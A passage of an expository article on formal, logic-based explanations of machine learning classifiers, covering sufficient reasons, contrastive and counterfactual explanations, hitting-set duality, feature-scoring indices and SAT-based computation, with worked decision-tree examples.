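# Formal explanations of machine learning classifiers: guarantees, locality and trust

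## Classifiers, explanations and the call for guarantees

A formal explanation of a machine learning classifier's decision comes with a proof. Most often it consists of a few input features and a proof that fixing them at their current values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Computer scientists have worked on such explanations since 2018, mainly with tools from logic and automated reasoning, under the names formal, symbolic or logic-based explainable AI. This work is a small part of explainable AI, where most methods in everyday use are heuristic, meaning that their results come without such a proof. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that explanations without this rigor breed distrust in high-risk and safety-critical work, where people need trust most. He is one of the founders of the formal approach, and his claim needs testing.

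A classifier is a function that assigns a class to every combination of feature values. Suppose a bank describes each loan application by four features: the applicant's credit band (low, middle or high), whether the applicant has a job, the size of the loan (small, medium or large), and whether the applicant has defaulted before. The classes are "approve" and "refuse". The 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations of feature values make up the feature space. In symbols, if feature *i* takes its values from a domain D*ᵢ*, the feature space is F = D₁ × … × D*ₘ*, and the classifier is a function κ from F to the set of classes. The instance is the input whose prediction someone wants explained, such as a refused application for a large loan from someone in the middle credit band who has a job and has never defaulted.

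Under this definition, the feature space contains every combination of feature values, including those that seldom or never occur, such as, perhaps, a high credit band together with an earlier default. The definition also does not require the classifier to be right. κ is a function from applications to answers, and some of the people it refuses would have repaid.

With 36 combinations, the bank could print the whole function on one page. Real classifiers are usually far too large for that. People call them black boxes because a user can submit an input and read the output, but cannot see, or cannot follow, what happens in between. An explanation method that needs only inputs and outputs is called model-agnostic, because it works on any classifier.

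### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation accounts for a single prediction or a small group of them, while a global explanation describes the classifier as a whole. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference with regression, where a model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients explain the model globally. For a single applicant, each coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature shows how much the feature contributed to the score, which is a local explanation.

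Three heuristic methods for local explanation come up throughout the literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the oldest, LIME. LIME generates many altered copies of the instance, collects the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The user sees a short list of features with weights. In the paper's running example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu; sneezing and headache count toward the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

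SHAP also gives each feature a number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based these scores on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The scores add up to the actual output minus the average output. If the bank's model approves with probability 0.7 on average and gives this applicant 0.2, the scores sum to −0.5.

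*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same when a sampling procedure varies everything else. The threshold in the paper's experiments was 95 percent. For a model of 400 decision trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will turn out bad, one anchor was a FICO credit score of at most 649.

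Calling SHAP a heuristic is slightly unfair, since Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning scores has three properties they consider desirable. But the exact scores are hard to compute, so practical versions approximate them, often by assuming that the features are independent. The theorem also concerns how to divide an average among the features, and does not establish that any group of features determines the decision.

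### What an operator needs from an explanation

The operator is the person who sees the classifier's output and must decide whether to act on it, such as a loan officer, a doctor, or a judge who receives an estimate of whether a defendant will be arrested again. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. An operator usually has to decide whether to trust each prediction after someone else has decided to deploy the model.

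Operators may know things about the case or the subject that were not in the classifier's training data, and the hope is that an explanation lets them use this knowledge. One experiment in the LIME paper shows how that could work, although it concerned a model's developers rather than its operators. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the test posts. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The problem was not visible in the accuracy figure, but anyone who could read the explanation could spot it. An explanation only helps in this way if it is true of the classifier.

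Phillips and colleagues turn such expectations into four principles, which make a useful neutral standard because NIST has no explanation method of its own to defend:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output.
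- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident of its answer.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. If the bank's classifier refuses a reliable borrower because the loan is large, an explanation that cites the size of the loan is accurate, but the refusal is still a mistake. They also note that the principles can conflict, since a detailed account of a system's processing may be accurate but of little use to its reader.

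A proof helps most directly with explanation accuracy and much less with knowledge limits, the fourth principle. In NIST's example, a program that identifies bird species is given a picture of an apple and should report that it can find no bird. If it answers "robin" instead, some set of pixels will provably guarantee that answer, just as one would for a photograph of a robin. Phillips and colleagues found little work of any kind on knowledge limits to review in 2021.

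The European Union's AI Act will impose similar requirements on behalf of the operator. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems will have to supply them in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The passage does not require proofs, and whether a proved explanation would help a person do any of these things depends on people as well as logic.

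### Two beginnings

A Bayesian network classifier computes the probability of a class from the features and answers "yes" when that probability reaches a threshold. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) observed that such a classifier, however it arrives at its answers, defines a function from feature values to yes or no. They translated this function into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart whose answers are guaranteed to match the classifier's, and computed explanations from the diagram.

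Their worked example admits or rejects university applicants on four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and having the expected grades. The classifier admits anyone whose probability is at least 0.5. One first-time applicant has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades. This applicant's probability is 0.2552, so the classifier rejects the application, and the explanation consists of the exam and the grades. Anyone can check the proof by hand. With those two features fixed, the other three combinations of work experience and first-time status give probabilities of 0.0354, 0.0016 and 0.0002, all below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every applicant with that exam result and those grades.

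With four yes-or-no features there are only 16 possible applicants, but with thirty there are more than a billion, so the approach depends on methods that reach the same certainty without checking every case.

Shih and colleagues wrote that questions such as why a classifier turned down a loan or recommended surgery are central to assigning blame and responsibility. They did not set out to attack heuristic methods, and they treated anchors as a probabilistic relative of their own explanations. When the other features change, the prediction is highly likely to stay the same under an anchor and does so with probability 1 under their explanations.

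A few months later, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) made a sharper complaint in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, objecting that most earlier work relied on heuristics "with no guarantees of quality". They also wanted a method that did not depend on one family of models, so they used abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. The observation is the prediction, the candidate hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the background knowledge is the classifier, written as a set of constraints. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then searches for an input that keeps the chosen feature values but receives a different class. If no such input exists, the chosen values are enough to force the prediction. The method applies to any model that can be written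 as constraints that a solver can handle, and Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated it on small neural networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) regards the two origins as independent and their definitions as equivalent. In 2018, "quality" mostly meant size, and the complaint was that a heuristic did not guarantee that its explanation was close to the shortest possible. By 2026, Marques-Silva makes the stronger complaint that methods without formal guarantees can produce plainly erroneous results.

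When Ignatiev and colleagues explained how a network told one handwritten digit from another, the explanations kept on average about 64 percent of the image's 784 pixels. Which pixels remained depended on the order in which the program tried to remove them. When it started from the top left corner, it kept the bottom of the image. The researchers called this result correct from a logical perspective, but conceded that it might give some users no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit.

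### The complaint outside the formal school

Researchers outside this school of logicians share much of its diagnosis. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), some of them at Germany's national metrology institute, argue that current methods "do not address well-defined problems". As a result, they say, popular methods systematically attribute importance to features that are independent of what the model is supposed to predict. They want researchers to define the problem before designing the method, with different standards of correctness for different uses. This differs somewhat from what Ignatiev and colleagues demand, because a formal explanation would rightly include a feature that forces the classifier's decision even if it has no bearing on whether the borrower repays.

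The most recent evidence comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, and only 11 percent gave any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. (On a random sample of 25 answers, the researchers' own reading agreed with the language model's 88 percent of the time, so the figures are approximate.)

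They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71 percent had used feature attribution, the family that includes LIME and SHAP. More than half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29 percent cited rigorous research behind it. Roughly three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful, although 44 percent said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. The sample is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who like explanations may be more likely to answer a survey about them.

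Moshkovitz and colleagues welcome proofs that a method has a stated property, but they do not endorse formal explanations as such. They warn against measures that are mathematically precise but practically meaningless, and they want tests of whether explanations improve people's performance on real tasks. Only 11 percent of the papers in their survey included a user study.

The case for formal explanations therefore depends on three questions. What does the proof establish about the classifier? Does it hold for every combination of feature values, only for those likely to occur, or only for those close to the instance? And what may an operator conclude from the explanation about whether to follow the prediction? The loan officer who learns that the size of the loan and the credit band together force a refusal has at least learned something true about the bank's classifier, but it is less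 clear what the officer can conclude about the applicant.

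## Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Formal explanations mainly use two definitions, one for why a classifier made a prediction and one for why it did not make a different one. What a proof establishes depends on which definition it uses.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a conference talk, illustrated both with a decision tree small enough to check by hand. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch that matches the feature's value until it reaches a class. This tree has four features, x₁ to x₄, each with the value 0 or 1, and two classes, 0 and 1:

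| Tests along the path | Class |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 0 | 0 |

The class is 1 when x₁ and x₃ are both 1, or when x₁ is 0 and at least one of x₂ and x₄ is 1. For the instance (0, 0, 1, 1), the tree tests x₁, x₂ and x₄ in turn and assigns class 1.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient set is a set of features that, fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the prediction. If v is the instance, a set S of features is sufficient when

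∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v).

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "if … then". Every input in the feature space that agrees with the instance on S must receive the same class, so a single exception refutes the claim.

The features tested on the instance's own path form a sufficient set, {1, 2, 4}, because any input with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1 follows the same path to class 1, whatever its x₃. But feature 2 is superfluous. All four inputs with x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 belong to class 1, because the tree assigns class 1 immediately if x₂ = 1 and tests x₄ if x₂ = 0. Features 1 and 4 are both necessary in this set. If only x₁ is fixed, the input can be (0, 0, 1, 0), which is not in class 1, and if only x₄ is fixed, it can be (1, 0, 0, 1), which is not in class 1 either. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set without superfluous features, so {1, 4} is a sufficient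 reason.

The instance has exactly one other sufficient reason, {3, 4}. If x₃ and x₄ are both 1, the class is 1 whatever the value of x₁. The path through the tree is a poor guide to the reasons for the prediction, because it tests x₂, which is in neither sufficient reason, and never tests x₃, which is in one of them.

Even specialists can miss a sufficient reason when they inspect a decision tree. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skip" for long items and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, they give the length and the thread as the reason for "read", and conclude by inspection that there is no other. But the length and the author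 are also sufficient, since the tree predicts "read" for any short item by a known author.

A sufficient reason has two guarantees, sufficiency and irredundancy. Sufficiency means that someone who knows only that x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 can be certain of the class. An explanation that isn't sufficient is therefore false. The set of all features is always sufficient, because only the instance itself matches the instance on every feature, so sufficiency alone doesn't exclude unnecessary features. Irredundancy means that for each feature in the reason, some input agrees with the instance on the reason's other features but receives a different class. A sufficient explanation that isn't irredundant is still true, but longer than necessary.

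Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. A program can therefore check that a sufficient set is irredundant by trying to remove each feature on its own, without testing every smaller subset.

An irredundant reason need not be the smallest. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) describes a tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids by their fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. For a plant with all four traits, fragrance and sympodial growth form a sufficient reason. Having one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth is another. This second reason has three features instead of two, but it is irredundant because removing any one of them would mean the rest no longer guarantee the classification.

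Finding a smallest reason is much harder than finding an irredundant one. The 2018 method of Ignatiev and colleagues needs one solver call per feature to find an irredundant reason, but exponentially many in the worst case to find a smallest one. The extra work often shortens the reason little or not at all. Audemard and colleagues computed both kinds for decision trees and reported the sizes for twelve datasets. The median size was the same in eleven of them, and in the twelfth it was 14 features for irredundant reasons and 13 for smallest ones.

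### Contrastive explanations

A refused applicant may be less interested in why the bank refused than in why it did not approve. Ignatiev and colleagues introduced a formal answer to this question in 2020, drawing on research in the social sciences which found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the prediction while all the others stay as they are. A set C of features has this property when

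∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in C) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so a single input, called a witness, is enough to prove the claim. To count as a contrastive explanation, C must also be irredundant, meaning that no smaller part of it could alter the prediction.

In the running example, {4} is a contrastive explanation because changing x₄ alone gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class 0. No other single feature can change the class, but changing x₁ and x₃ together does, giving (1, 0, 0, 1). The contrastive explanations are therefore {4} and {1, 3}.

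A set of features is sufficient exactly when no change to the features outside it can alter the prediction. For example, {1, 4} is sufficient because no change to x₂ and x₃ leads to class 0. A sufficient reason guarantees the prediction for every input that matches it, whereas a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to its features would alter the prediction, without giving the new values. When each feature has two values, there is only one possible change. But a refused applicant in the middle credit band who receives the explanation {credit band} learns that another band would have led to approval, though not which one.

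### One idea under several names

The same definitions appear under competing names. "Prime implicant" comes from logic, where an implicant is a set of conditions that makes a formula true, and it is prime if no smaller part of it does. "Abductive explanation" refers to the abduction that Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2018. Marques-Silva lists several of the names on one of his slides and asks whether the field should "stop splitting hairs".

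| Term | Meaning | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set | Forces the prediction, perhaps with superfluous features | Weak abductive explanation, WAXp, reason |
| Sufficient reason | Forces the prediction, with no superfluous feature | Abductive explanation, AXp, prime implicant explanation, PI-explanation |
| Smallest sufficient reason | A sufficient reason with the fewest features | Minimal, minimum-size or cardinality-minimal sufficient reason |
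| Contrastive explanation | Can alter the prediction, with no superfluous feature | CXp, necessary reason |

The terms "minimal" and "abductive explanation" vary in meaning between papers. Marques-Silva and colleagues usually use "minimal" to mean that no feature is superfluous, while Audemard and colleagues use it to mean that the number of features is as low as possible. Audemard and colleagues also call any sufficient set an "abductive explanation", even if it contains superfluous features.

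### Hitting-set duality

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the sufficient reasons of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

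In the example, a set that intersects both contrastive explanations, {4} and {1, 3}, must contain feature 4 and at least one of features 1 and 3. The minimal such sets are {1, 4} and {3, 4}, the two sufficient reasons. Conversely, a set that intersects both sufficient reasons must contain either feature 4 or both features 1 and 3, so the minimal such sets are the contrastive explanations {4} and {1, 3}.

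A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, then changing the features in that explanation can change the class while leaving S untouched, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on S but has a different class. The features on which this input differs from the instance include a contrastive explanation, and S contains none of them. The sufficient reasons are the sufficient sets that stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

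Ignatiev and colleagues reached the result differently, using Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. They combined the instance's feature values with the false statement that the classifier did not make its prediction, which produces a contradiction. A subset-minimal set of feature values that preserves the contradiction is a sufficient reason, and a subset-minimal set whose removal resolves it is a contrastive explanation. Logicians had spent decades developing algorithms to find such sets, and the duality made them usable for explaining classifiers.

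Duality also offers a way to find a sufficient reason with the fewest features. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations is such a reason. Finding a smallest hitting set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can often do it. The duality also holds when explanations give ranges of values instead of single values, according to *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023).

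### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for the instance, and necessary if it appears in all of them. In the example, features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant, feature 4 is also necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature is in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation, so both kinds of explanation give the same relevant features.

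A prediction may have no necessary features. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) gives an example in which the sufficient reasons for a classifier's prediction are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so any two of the three features are enough to guarantee it. Each feature is relevant because it appears in at least one sufficient reason, but none is necessary because none appears in all of them.

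By duality, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction. For a feature with two values, this is easy to test by switching the value, rerunning the classifier and checking whether the predicted class changes. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) uses this kind of shortcut to show that necessity is efficient to detect even in neural networks. Relevance is usually harder to test, because it requires finding a sufficient reason that contains the feature or proving that none exists. For decision trees, efficient methods exist for both.

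Relevance is a local notion, so Capdevielle and Cifuentes add a global one. They call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input. Feature 2 is irrelevant to the instance but useful, because (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class 0 and (0, 1, 1, 0) belongs to class 1. An operator who learns that a feature was irrelevant to one decision should not conclude that the classifier ignores it.

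Even for the instance itself, the value of an irrelevant feature can affect whether changing another feature changes the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes the value of an irrelevant feature as "absolutely unimportant for either keeping or changing the prediction". This is right about keeping the prediction, in the sense that x₂ makes no difference once the features of any sufficient reason are fixed. No contrastive explanation contains feature 2 either, but x₂ still matters for changing the prediction. Setting x₄ to 0 changes the class to 0 only because x₂ is 0. If x₂ were 1, the class would stay 1.

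### Counterfactuals

The last point matters most to someone who wants to act on an explanation. "Change x₄ and the class will be 0" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were different. Marques-Silva notes that counterfactual and contrastive explanations can differ, although some researchers use the two terms as synonyms.

In the philosophical account that goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in all those closest to the actual one. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and a natural measure of distance is the number of features on which two inputs differ. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) used this idea to define a formal explanation consisting of all the closest inputs with a different class.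 In the running example there is only one, (0, 0, 1, 0), which differs on one feature. The contrastive explanation {1, 3} contains no superfluous features, but it is excluded because its witness differs on two.

The difficulty is that there can be very many closest inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore proposed a second kind, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which has three parts:

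- the features to change
- a witness, which supplies their new values
- the support, a set of features that must keep their present values

All the remaining features may vary, and the classifier is still certain to give a different class from the original one.

For {4}, the witness is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the support is {1, 2}. Setting x₄ to 0 while keeping x₁ and x₂ at 0 leads to class 0 whatever x₃ is. Feature 2 is needed here even though it is irrelevant to the original prediction. For {1, 3}, the witness is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the support is empty. No other feature has to be held fixed, because every input with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0 belongs to class 0.

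To compute such an explanation, a program finds a contrastive explanation and its witness, then finds a sufficient reason for the witness's class that contains all the changed features. The other features in that reason are the support. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that a suitable reason always exists and that the irredundant sets of features to change are the same as the contrastive explanations. The new definition therefore adds no new sets of features to change, but it specifies when a change is certain to work.

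The tests covered 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. For ensembles of decision trees, the method took a median of half a second per prediction. Collecting all the closest inputs hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases, and one case that finished had 17,697 closest inputs. The median conjunctive explanation changed one feature and held seven in place. For neural networks, the median support was 17 features in datasets that averaged about 27, so the guarantee often amounted to changing one feature and keeping most of the others fixed. These networks were small, with at most 1,121 adjustable parameters.

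Ignatiev and colleagues compared the formal explanations with the output of three heuristic tools that search for a single input with a different class. DiCE was the strongest of the three at keeping the number of changes low. The formal explanation changed as few features as DiCE or fewer in 87 percent of the comparisons for tree ensembles and 80 percent for neural networks. DiCE could change fewer in the rest because the formal method removes superfluous changes but does not search for the smallest set. None of the formal definitions requires that a person be able to make the change, so an applicant's age can be a contrastive explanation as easily as the size of the loan.

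### The problem of too many reasons

A prediction can have more than a billion sufficient reasons. Suppose that its contrastive explanations are 30 disjoint pairs of features. By duality, every sufficient reason contains exactly one feature from each pair and no others, so there are 2³⁰ sufficient reasons.

Such numbers also occur in practice. Audemard and colleagues trained decision trees on 90 datasets and counted the sufficient reasons for up to 100 predictions per tree. The medians for three of the datasets, two on criminal recidivism and one on loans, show how wide the range is:

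| Dataset | Features in one sufficient reason | Necessary features | Relevant features | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 14 | 6 | 60 | 10,387 | 54 |
| Lending | 16 | 8 | 226 | about 459 trillion | 157 |

Even with a decision tree, supposedly one of the easiest classifiers to understand, one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Two of these, compared side by side, differed on many pixels.

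*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) raises a serious objection to showing an operator a single reason. Its example is a loan model that approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions has three sufficient reasons: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Someone who sees only {age, purpose} learns something true, but cannot tell whether the credit score played any part. The proof guarantees that the reason is sufficient but gives no grounds for choosing it over the other two, and the choice may be as accidental as it was in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits.

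Showing all the reasons avoids having to choose one, but nobody can read 459 trillion of them. A user could ask for a few at a time. With *ExplAIner* (2026), a query language for explanations, the user can request a second reason by querying for a smallest-by-inclusion sufficient set that does not contain every element of the first. In the running example, someone who has {1, 4} would get {3, 4}. This helps a curious user, although the second reason is as arbitrary as the first.

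The complete list of contrastive explanations is often more manageable than the list of sufficient reasons. For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues showed that all of them can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the tree. A list of 157 is still too long for a busy loan officer, but it contains the same information as the 459 trillion sufficient reasons, because either collection can be derived from the other by duality. The necessary and relevant features give a shorter summary. In the example, feature 4 is necessary and features 1 and 3 are also relevant. This summary leaves out how the features combine, so it does not show that feature 4 together with either of the other two is sufficient.

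Another approach is to admit that some reasons are better than others and let the reader's preferences decide. Audemard and colleagues followed it in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022), with four ways to describe what a reader wants:

- a set of acceptable features
- a logical condition that the reason must meet
- a ranking of features by priority
- a numerical cost for each feature

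They applied these four ways of describing preferences to random forests, in which many decision trees vote. Finding a preferred sufficient reason for a forest is computationally hard under all four, so they instead used sufficient sets of features that force the votes of more than half the trees. These sets can contain superfluous features, but are quick to find under every description except numerical costs. In practice, preferences could greatly reduce the number of candidates.

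The person who states the preferences may not be the person who reads the explanation. Audemard and colleagues suggest that a list of acceptable features could keep protected characteristics out of explanations. But if a bank's classifier relies on an applicant's sex and some sufficient reason omits it, the bank could show that reason without saying anything false. It could not do this if sex were a necessary feature, because every sufficient reason would then include it. An auditor would therefore want the list of relevant features as well as the preferred reason.

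Another option is to look for explanations that recur across many inputs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports thousands of explanations per image, expressed in human-readable concepts instead of pixels. Yet for most of the model behaviors studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover all the images. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. Recurring explanations are more useful for studying a model's general behavior than for deciding a single case.

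Biradar and colleagues prefer to combine all the reasons into a score for each feature. They adapt two of their scores from measures of voting power and the third from a measure of causal responsibility:

- The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient reasons that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but a reason with *k* features adds only 1/*k*.
- The Responsibility index is 1/*k* for the smallest reason that contains the feature.

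Applied to the decision tree and to the loan model, they give these results:

| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tree: x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree: x₃ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tree: x₄ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Loan: age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loan: purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Loan: credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan: bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

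The indices give different results. The Holler-Packel index does not distinguish the credit score from age, although the credit score is sufficient on its own. The Responsibility index does not distinguish x₄ from x₁, although x₄ is necessary.

Biradar and colleagues defend each index with a set of axioms, which are properties that a score ought to have, and prove that no other index satisfies that set. All three indices give irrelevant features a score of zero and do not depend on the order in which the features are numbered. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices share a third axiom, under which a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it and never falls when their number grows. These two indices differ in the required total of the scores. In the tree, the Holler-Packel scores must add up to 4, the combined size of the two reasons, and the Deegan-Packel scores to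 2, the number of reasons. Someone who uses an index instead of choosing one reason must still choose which axioms to accept.

Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy those three axioms and also meet the natural requirement that the features' scores always add up to 1. If {1} is the only sufficient reason for a prediction, feature 1 must receive the full score of 1. If another prediction has two sufficient reasons, {1} and {2}, feature 1 must keep its score of 1 because it is in exactly the same reason as before. Feature 2 is in the same position, so it must also receive 1, and the total is 2.

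They also tested the three indices on classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP. One classifier used race to decide realistic cases from the COMPAS data, but switched to harmless features for the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP tend to generate. In the version aimed at LIME, LIME never placed race among its top three features, while the indices ranked it first in 84 to 92 percent of cases. In the version aimed at SHAP, SHAP ranked race first in 42 percent of cases, while the indices did so in at least 86 percent. The indices are robust to this deception because they are based on sufficient reasons.

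The scores do not provide the guarantee that a sufficient reason does. In the tree, x₁ and x₃ both have positive scores, but fixing the two of them does not force the prediction, and a reader cannot tell this from the scores alone. At least for decision trees, the scores can be computed quickly even when there are many sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues calculated a version of the Holler-Packel index, the share of all sufficient reasons that contain a given feature, by counting the reasons without listing them. The median time was at most one second for 87 of their 90 datasets.

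## Computing the explanations and checking the software

A person can find the explanations for a four-feature tree by inspection, but larger classifiers require software. A program translates the classifier into a logical formula, and a solver searches for counterexamples, which are inputs that have the same values for the chosen features but receive a different class. Because the solver's proof is about the formula, it holds for the classifier only if the translation is faithful and the program has no bugs.

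### From classifier to formula

Many of these programs use a solver for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The solver takes a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The solver either finds values that satisfy every clause or proves that no such values exist.

In the running example, the instance (0, 0, 1, 1) belongs to class 1, so a counterexample would be an input in class 0. Three clauses describe these inputs by ruling out the three paths that lead to class 1:

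- ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃
- x₁ ∨ ¬x₂
- x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₄

The symbol ∨ means "or", x₁ means "feature 1 has the value 1", and ¬x₁ means "feature 1 has the value 0". Six of the 16 inputs satisfy all three clauses, and these are exactly the inputs in class 0.

To test whether {1, 4} is sufficient, the program adds x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1. The second clause then requires x₂ to be 0 and the third requires it to be 1, which is a contradiction. No input in class 0 therefore has x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1, so {1, 4} is sufficient. To test {1}, the program adds only x₁ = 0, and the solver finds a counterexample such as (0, 0, 1, 0). On harder formulas, a solver has to guess some values and backtrack when they lead to a contradiction. It records which values caused each contradiction so that it doesn't try them together again.

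For trees, a few true-or-false variables are enough to encode a numerical feature, even if it can take infinitely many values. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) encode random forests and boosted trees. In a boosted model, each tree adds to or subtracts from the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. One of their examples uses six boosted trees to assign iris flowers to three species. The trees compare petal length with four thresholds (2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85). Two lengths between the same thresholds always have the same effect, so four variables cover every possible length. Extra clauses connect the variables, for instance by requiring that a length below 2.45 is also below 3.

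The formula must also describe how the trees' outputs combine. For a forest that decides by majority vote, clauses that count votes are enough. For boosted trees, Izza and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver, which finds the best solution rather than just any solution. It maximizes the score of a rival class minus the score of the predicted class. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the prediction cannot change. The solver can stop once it has determined whether the maximum is negative, without computing the exact value.

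For example, the iris model classifies a flower with a petal length of 1.4 as *setosa*. With that length fixed, *setosa* scores 0.72284 whatever the other measurements are, while *versicolor* can reach 0.64125 at most and *virginica* always scores −0.41645. Petal length alone is therefore a sufficient reason for this classification.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all the features fixed and release them one at a time. If the class still cannot change, the program leaves the feature free. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program fixes the feature again. The result depends on the order, as two runs on the running example show:

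| Order | Feature released | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none | drop 1 |
| | 2 | 3, 4 | none | drop 2 |
| | 3 | 4 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | keep 3 |
| | 4 | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | keep 4 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | none | drop 3 |
| | 2 | 1, 4 | none | drop 2 |
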